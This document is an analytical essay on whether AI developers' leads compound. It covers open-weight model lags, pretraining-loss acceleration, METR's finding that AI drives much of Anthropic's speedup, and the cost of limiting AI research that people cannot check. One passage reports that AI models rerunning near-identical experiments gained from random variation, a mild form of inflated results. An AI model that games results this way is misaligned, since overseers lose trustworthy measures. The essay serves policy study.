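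The effect of such a lag would depend on how fast economies grow. If output doubled every year, a follower 93 days behind would be 84% of the leader's size. If it doubled every month, the follower would be 12% of the leader's size. The leader could lengthen the lag with export controls on chips, which Davidson considers the most likely way to block diffusion. If these doubled the lag to about six months, the follower would be 70% of the leader's size with yearly doubling and 1.4% with monthly doubling.

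### Why a gap in scores is not a gap in growth

A benchmark score measures a model's ability at one moment. Two developers can be far apart in ability and still improve at the same speed, in which case the lag between them stays constant. If the one behind had a growth handicap, the lag would get longer over time.

Kimi's lag rose from 64 days on 4 November to 93 days on 3 December only because 29 days passed without a better open-weight model. Comparing lags on release days makes more sense. Raschka gives 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Ergo. If open-weight developers improved 10% more slowly than the leaders, their lag would grow by about 73 days every two years. If they improved 1% more slowly, it would grow by about a week over the same period. The release-day lags vary by as much as 111 days, which is too much for us to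 detect a handicap of either size.

Scores also have no natural unit. The last few points may be much harder to gain or much more valuable, so a model with 55 points isn't simply 5% less efficient than one with 58. Willison notes that Kimi cost half as much to use as Opus 5.5, though it scored only three points lower. Moonshot may have set a low price to attract users. But if customers will pay twice as much for slightly better performance, a small shortfall in performance could cut a developer's revenue sharply and leave it less money to train its next model.

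Interconnects, a publication about AI models, describes a similar pattern. Open models make a task cheap once they can do it, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. Open models are always catching up, but the gap doesn't necessarily grow.

### Whether leads feed on themselves

The most striking acceleration is in OpenAI's data. Language models first learn to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and their pretraining loss measures how badly they predict text they haven't seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

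A gap in scores can also be misleading, because the lag it represents depends on how fast models are improving. A model whose loss was 0.022 higher than the leader's was a year behind at the old rate, but is only 51 days behind at the new rate.

Loss doesn't measure everything that makes a model useful. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). We also can't use loss to compare companies directly, because the figures depend on the training data and on how each model divides text into pieces (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

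The faster fall may not be self-reinforcing either. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research at once, which would mean the company was catching up on delayed progress. Broader capability indexes don't show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use additional output, which could explain the discrepancy.

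METR's study of Anthropic examined AI's contribution to research more directly. It estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), though the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

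In Davidson's equation, however, the leader's growth rate has to keep rising, and rise faster than the follower's. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI and Anthropic have each sped up only once. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company's progress was otherwise fairly steady. OpenAI took the lead after its acceleration, and Anthropic overtook it after its own.

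If having a lead had helped companies extend it in those years, OpenAI should have pulled further ahead. It didn't, which is good evidence about the recent past but weaker evidence about 2027, because AI did much less of the research in 2024. Whether progress accelerated also depends on the measure. Epoch AI found that it did on three of four measures, around the arrival of reasoning models. The exception was a set of tasks that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools.

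Epoch AI has also tested whether AI can invent training methods without human help. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time to find a new way to improve an already trained model. They compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. Both models reran nearly identical experiments and benefited from random variation. Sol's method produced 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after the researchers adjusted for slower training and excluded improvements from repeated runs. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

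METR's and Epoch AI's findings are compatible because METR studied a company where people and AI work together, while Epoch AI studied AI working alone on one invention. A lead could compound by making human researchers faster long before AI can replace them. Epoch AI's experiment also suggests that copying takes skill. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably learned about the human method in training, but they didn't fully match its results.

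### What safety costs

Direct measurements of the alignment tax are scarce. The closest recent case is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot deliberately weakened. 字母榜's *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the weakened model still beat GPT-6 Astra on a programming test, by 65.7% to 58.2%. These scores don't show how well Kimi would have programmed without the change, but the weakened model was still competitive.

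A shortfall in effective computing power is equivalent to a delay. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated in 2025 that larger training runs, more efficient algorithms and improvements made after pretraining together had the same effect as a 30-fold yearly increase in training computation. At that rate, a developer with 1% less effective computing is about one day behind, and one with 10% less is about 11 days behind. A developer that needs twice as much computing for the same result is about 74 days behind, less than Kimi's lag in December.

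Outside scrutiny needn't take much labour. METR's study of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's work. Anthropic's redactions suggest that it worried more about what competitors might learn than about the labour.

A common limit could remove the relative handicap, but only if it covers every important way of improving models. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Lorica notes Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning instead. A developer that was better at reinforcement learning would then lose less from the limit than its competitors.

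The largest handicap may come from refusing to let AI do research that people can't check. If METR is right that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic, then without that help the company would be improving 1.18 times as fast as before, instead of 1.9 times. A developer that gave up the help entirely would therefore progress 38% more slowly and fall four and a half months behind in a year. It would have to retain about three quarters of the benefit to limit the handicap to 10%, and about 97% to limit it to 1%.
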